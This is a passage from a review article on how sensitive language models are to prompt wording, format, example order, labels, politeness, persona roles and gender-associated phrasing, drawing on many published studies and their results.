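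The range can only grow as researchers try more prompts, so the standard deviation, about 7.6 points here, is fairer for comparing studies. Neither measure shows whether the model gets the same questions right with each prompt. A model that scores 80% on the same 100 questions with two prompts could get as many as 40 of them right with one prompt but wrong with the other. Some answers also change when the prompt stays the same, because models often choose words partly at random. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) therefore compares how often answers change after reordering with how often they change when the same input is run again.

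### Early findings on format, order and labels

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering in few-shot prompts. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap, in Llama-2-13B, was 76 points. Format could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

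The order of examples could matter as much. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four labelled snippets from film reviews into all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The bad orders mostly led a model to give one label far too often, perhaps partly because of its attention to recent labels. A good order for one model could also be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% with a version of GPT-2 but 51.6% with a smaller version.

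Correct labels seemed to matter much less. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), random labels on 16 examples lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped mostly by showing what sort of input to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer. Ruis and colleagues' result with random labels on implicatures fits this pattern.

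### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues usually checked which of the allowed answers had the highest probability. This can misidentify a model's answer when the model is about to write "The correct answer is B". The next token is "The", so "A" and "B" both have tiny probabilities, and the more probable of the two may not be the answer the model would have written.

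Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared this kind of scoring with having a language model judge the written answer against the correct one. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With probability scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, and the standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On maths questions, where the scoring rules already recognized equivalent answers, the two methods gave similar results.

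Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their case is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual answers. When people graded the answers given under all 12 prompt templates, only 73% of questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did.

Order effects also look smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined ten sets of examples with ten orders, using GPT-5-nano and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The average standard deviation was 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. They stress that order matters nearly as much as the choice of examples, but both effects are modest. Still, with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten random orders would typically beat the worst by about six points, which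 is as large as some of the gains from putting Grice's theory in the prompt.

Moving a whole block of the prompt can have a different kind of effect. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 open models on reading comprehension, placing the passage either before or after the question and answer options. The difference in accuracy was about the same with and without instruction tuning, and examples helped little. A possible explanation is that when the options come first, attention can't bring information from the passage into their hidden states.

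Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured whether individual answers stayed the same:

consistency = variants that give the most common answer / all variants

Consistency is 0.9 if nine out of ten paraphrases lead to the same answer. Across four model families, average consistency under paraphrasing was 0.94 on factual questions and 0.89 on questions about opinions and values. Under changes of layout, it was 0.87 and 0.74. The lower scores for opinions make sense because those questions have no correct answer. Some questions about implied meaning also lack a single correct answer. For example, both readings of "some" are defensible, and Kou and colleagues found that the answer format could change which one a model favoured.

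Reordering the answer options gave by far the lowest consistency, 0.41, but this may be partly another scoring artefact. The paper explains how substitute labels such as "1" were converted back to "A", but doesn't clearly say that reordered options were matched by their content. If only the letters were recorded, a model that always chose the same option would seem to change its answer whenever that option's letter changed.

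### When wrong labels do matter

The labels in a prompt's examples can still affect a model's answers, despite Min and colleagues' finding. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated that finding, then tried eight examples that all had the same label. After eight "cat" labels, six small base models classified descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

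The models also answered with labels from the prompt when these were a mix of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, but a prompt whose answers are all nonsense words is good evidence that the next answer will be one too.

Liu also argues that Llama-3.2-1B encodes the right answer in its middle layers and later overrides it. When applied to those layers, the model's final prediction step favoured "dog" over "cat" nearly 100% of the time. However, the accuracy measure counted only items whose answer was "dog", so layers that favoured "dog" for every input would have scored just as well.

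In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reversed the labels instead, so that every favourable film review in the prompt was labelled unfavourable. With eight such examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on one set of reviews fell from 92% to 48%. The model followed the usual meaning of the labels about half the time and the reversed meaning the other half. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts can't make models of this size adopt reversed labels.

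Eight examples may have been too few. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model could learn reversed labels but needed many more examples than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned such tasks. Random labels probably do little harm because, unlike labels that are all the same or all reversed, they don't point consistently towards another rule.

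### Politeness and expert roles

The politeness of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy on one question without raising or lowering its accuracy overall. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the GPQA Diamond questions, asking each question 100 times beginning with "Please" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to". The choice changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points. If the runs were independent, a difference that large is not chance, since two sets of 100 runs would rarely differ by more than about 20 points. The differences went in both directions and balanced out over the whole set.

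Another common tip is to tell the model that it is an expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with no role, with a general role such as "experienced cardiologist", or with a detailed role that a search system chose for the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers on five-point scales. The last row averages six ratings, including the three above it.

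| Rating | No role | General expert | Best method of choosing a detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Average of all six ratings | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers seem more expert but less clear, with no gain in accuracy. The detailed roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). They also produced longer answers, which a model acting as judge may wrongly rate as deeper. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which personas didn't reliably improve answers to factual questions.

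These results fit the idea that a prompt selects a kind of text. Naming a cardiologist in the prompt elicits the way cardiologists write, but it doesn't add medical knowledge the model lacks. The evidence comes from a single small model, however. A role could also still help when the user wants a particular writing style.

### Phrasing associated with women's and men's language

Many features of a prompt are habits rather than deliberate choices. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters twice, once with these features and once in the more direct style that studies associate with men.

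Across four models, requests with the women-associated features generally produced documents with shorter words and easier sentences. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. The differences were small. In a follow-up experiment, job applications had a reading level of about grade 13.3 with the women-associated features and 13.7 without them. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but this is clear only for GPT-4's emails. Asking the model to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name had no detectable effect.

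The rewritten prompts may exaggerate the effect of ordinary phrasing. Annotators rated the realism of the women-associated versions at 3.35 on a five-point scale, and the men-associated ones at 4.33. One request for help with a sailing instructor's cover letter became a paragraph with several hedges and two tag questions. The rewriting sometimes changed the meaning too. "Let's compose an email together" invites a conversation, and one reply began by saying that the model would be happy to help. An opening like that makes a reply less formal even if the email itself doesn't change.

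Van Koevering and Field argue that models aren't simply copying the style of the prompt, because the prompt's formality explained only a small part of the variation in the reply's formality. This doesn't rule out copying, because the effect they want to explain is also a small part of that variation.

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe on the average hidden state of each prompt distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5, while a probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached only 71.7%. The high accuracy for style is unsurprising, since the two styles differ in their words by design. But the same probe was at chance on the token embeddings, which is odd because their average should already reveal words such as "maybe".

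For the patching test, they replaced hidden states from a women-associated prompt with those from its men-associated partner, one layer at a time. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If one run gives "Dear" and "Hi" 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the measure is about 0.5. Patching the early layers produced the largest changes, about 6.4 to 6.6 on average, and the effect declined gradually in later layers.

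Van Koevering and Field take this as evidence that the early layers cause the difference in style. But the measure goes up with any change in the output, even one that doesn't bring it closer to the reply to the other prompt. Values above 6 are so large that the patch may have disrupted the model instead of transferring a style. To find out, the researchers could check whether patching brings the output closer to what the model predicts after the men-associated prompt.

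They suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. The experiments give little support for that, since names had no effect and a tentative, chatty request is evidence that a less formal text will follow, whoever wrote the request. The practical concern remains either way, because if women hedge more often, they will get plainer documents more often. It is less clear that plainer documents are worse. In an incomplete comparison of GPT-4's documents, GPT-4 judged the author of the men-associated version more competent 25 times and the other author 11 times, with 67 ties.

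### Asking a model about language

Researchers often test a model's knowledge of language by asking it questions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the model's answers with the probabilities it assigns. For example, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can measure those two probabilities directly, or can quote the fragment and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

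The second test is harder because the model also has to report its preference. The hidden state at "cabinet" may strongly favour "are", but the model's answer comes several tokens later, after a question that contains the word "is". A model could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

Hu and Levy tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families on four tasks, comparing the probabilities the models assigned to text with their answers to prompts. The probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the answers, and the two agreed less as the task and prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction. When judging grammar, models did better if they saw both sentences of a pair than if they judged each one alone. Including examples in the prompts might have narrowed the gap between probabilities and answers, but Hu and Levy didn't test this.

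A failed prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. This may help explain why text-davinci-002 did better on implicatures when Ruis and colleagues compared its probabilities than when they asked it which exchange was coherent. But probabilities also reflect how common the words are, which can skew the comparison. Many questions about implied meaning also have no obvious pair of continuations to compare, so researchers often have to ask the model directly.

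### When prompting has been dependable

Models score higher and more consistently on familiar tasks. The largest version of GPT-3 in Lu and colleagues' experiments averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Examples help most where the model starts out weak. In Krishna Kumar's tests, eight correct examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41% to 78% at identifying questions with the same meaning, but only from 90% to 92.5% on one set of film reviews.

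Explicit instructions are usually safer than hints. Removing the instruction about answer format lowered accuracy in Meincke and colleagues' tests. In Kwon's birdhouse experiments, stating what the sender wanted made the reply much more suitable, while a vague hint made it worse.

More examples help only up to a point. Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. Lu and colleagues found that adding examples raised accuracy but didn't remove the effect of their order. Strong models may not need worked examples for some tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions no longer improved their accuracy on maths and mainly showed them how to format the answer, though weaker models might still benefit.

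Larger models are often less sensitive to prompt changes, but not always. In Li and colleagues' tests of example order, the standard deviation fell from 2.2 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 in the 7-billion-parameter one, but it was 2.8 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.3 in GPT-5-nano. Liu's repeated labels hurt performance most in Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested. Most of the evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from small or older models, so it is a poor guide to how sensitive the strongest current models are.

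Prompting is most dependable when the user can check the output. Li and colleagues tried many orders of the examples on a separate set of questions with known answers and kept the best. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they found, and about 250 questions were enough to choose between them. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another, so users have to test the orders on questions like the ones they will give the model.

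There is no single correct way to write a news report or a reply to a friend, but feature counts can show whether a collection of reports resembles human ones. In Nieth and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt didn't change which models came closest. For a single question about what somebody meant, a user can word the question several ways and compare the answers. Agreement doesn't prove the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, but disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any one answer.
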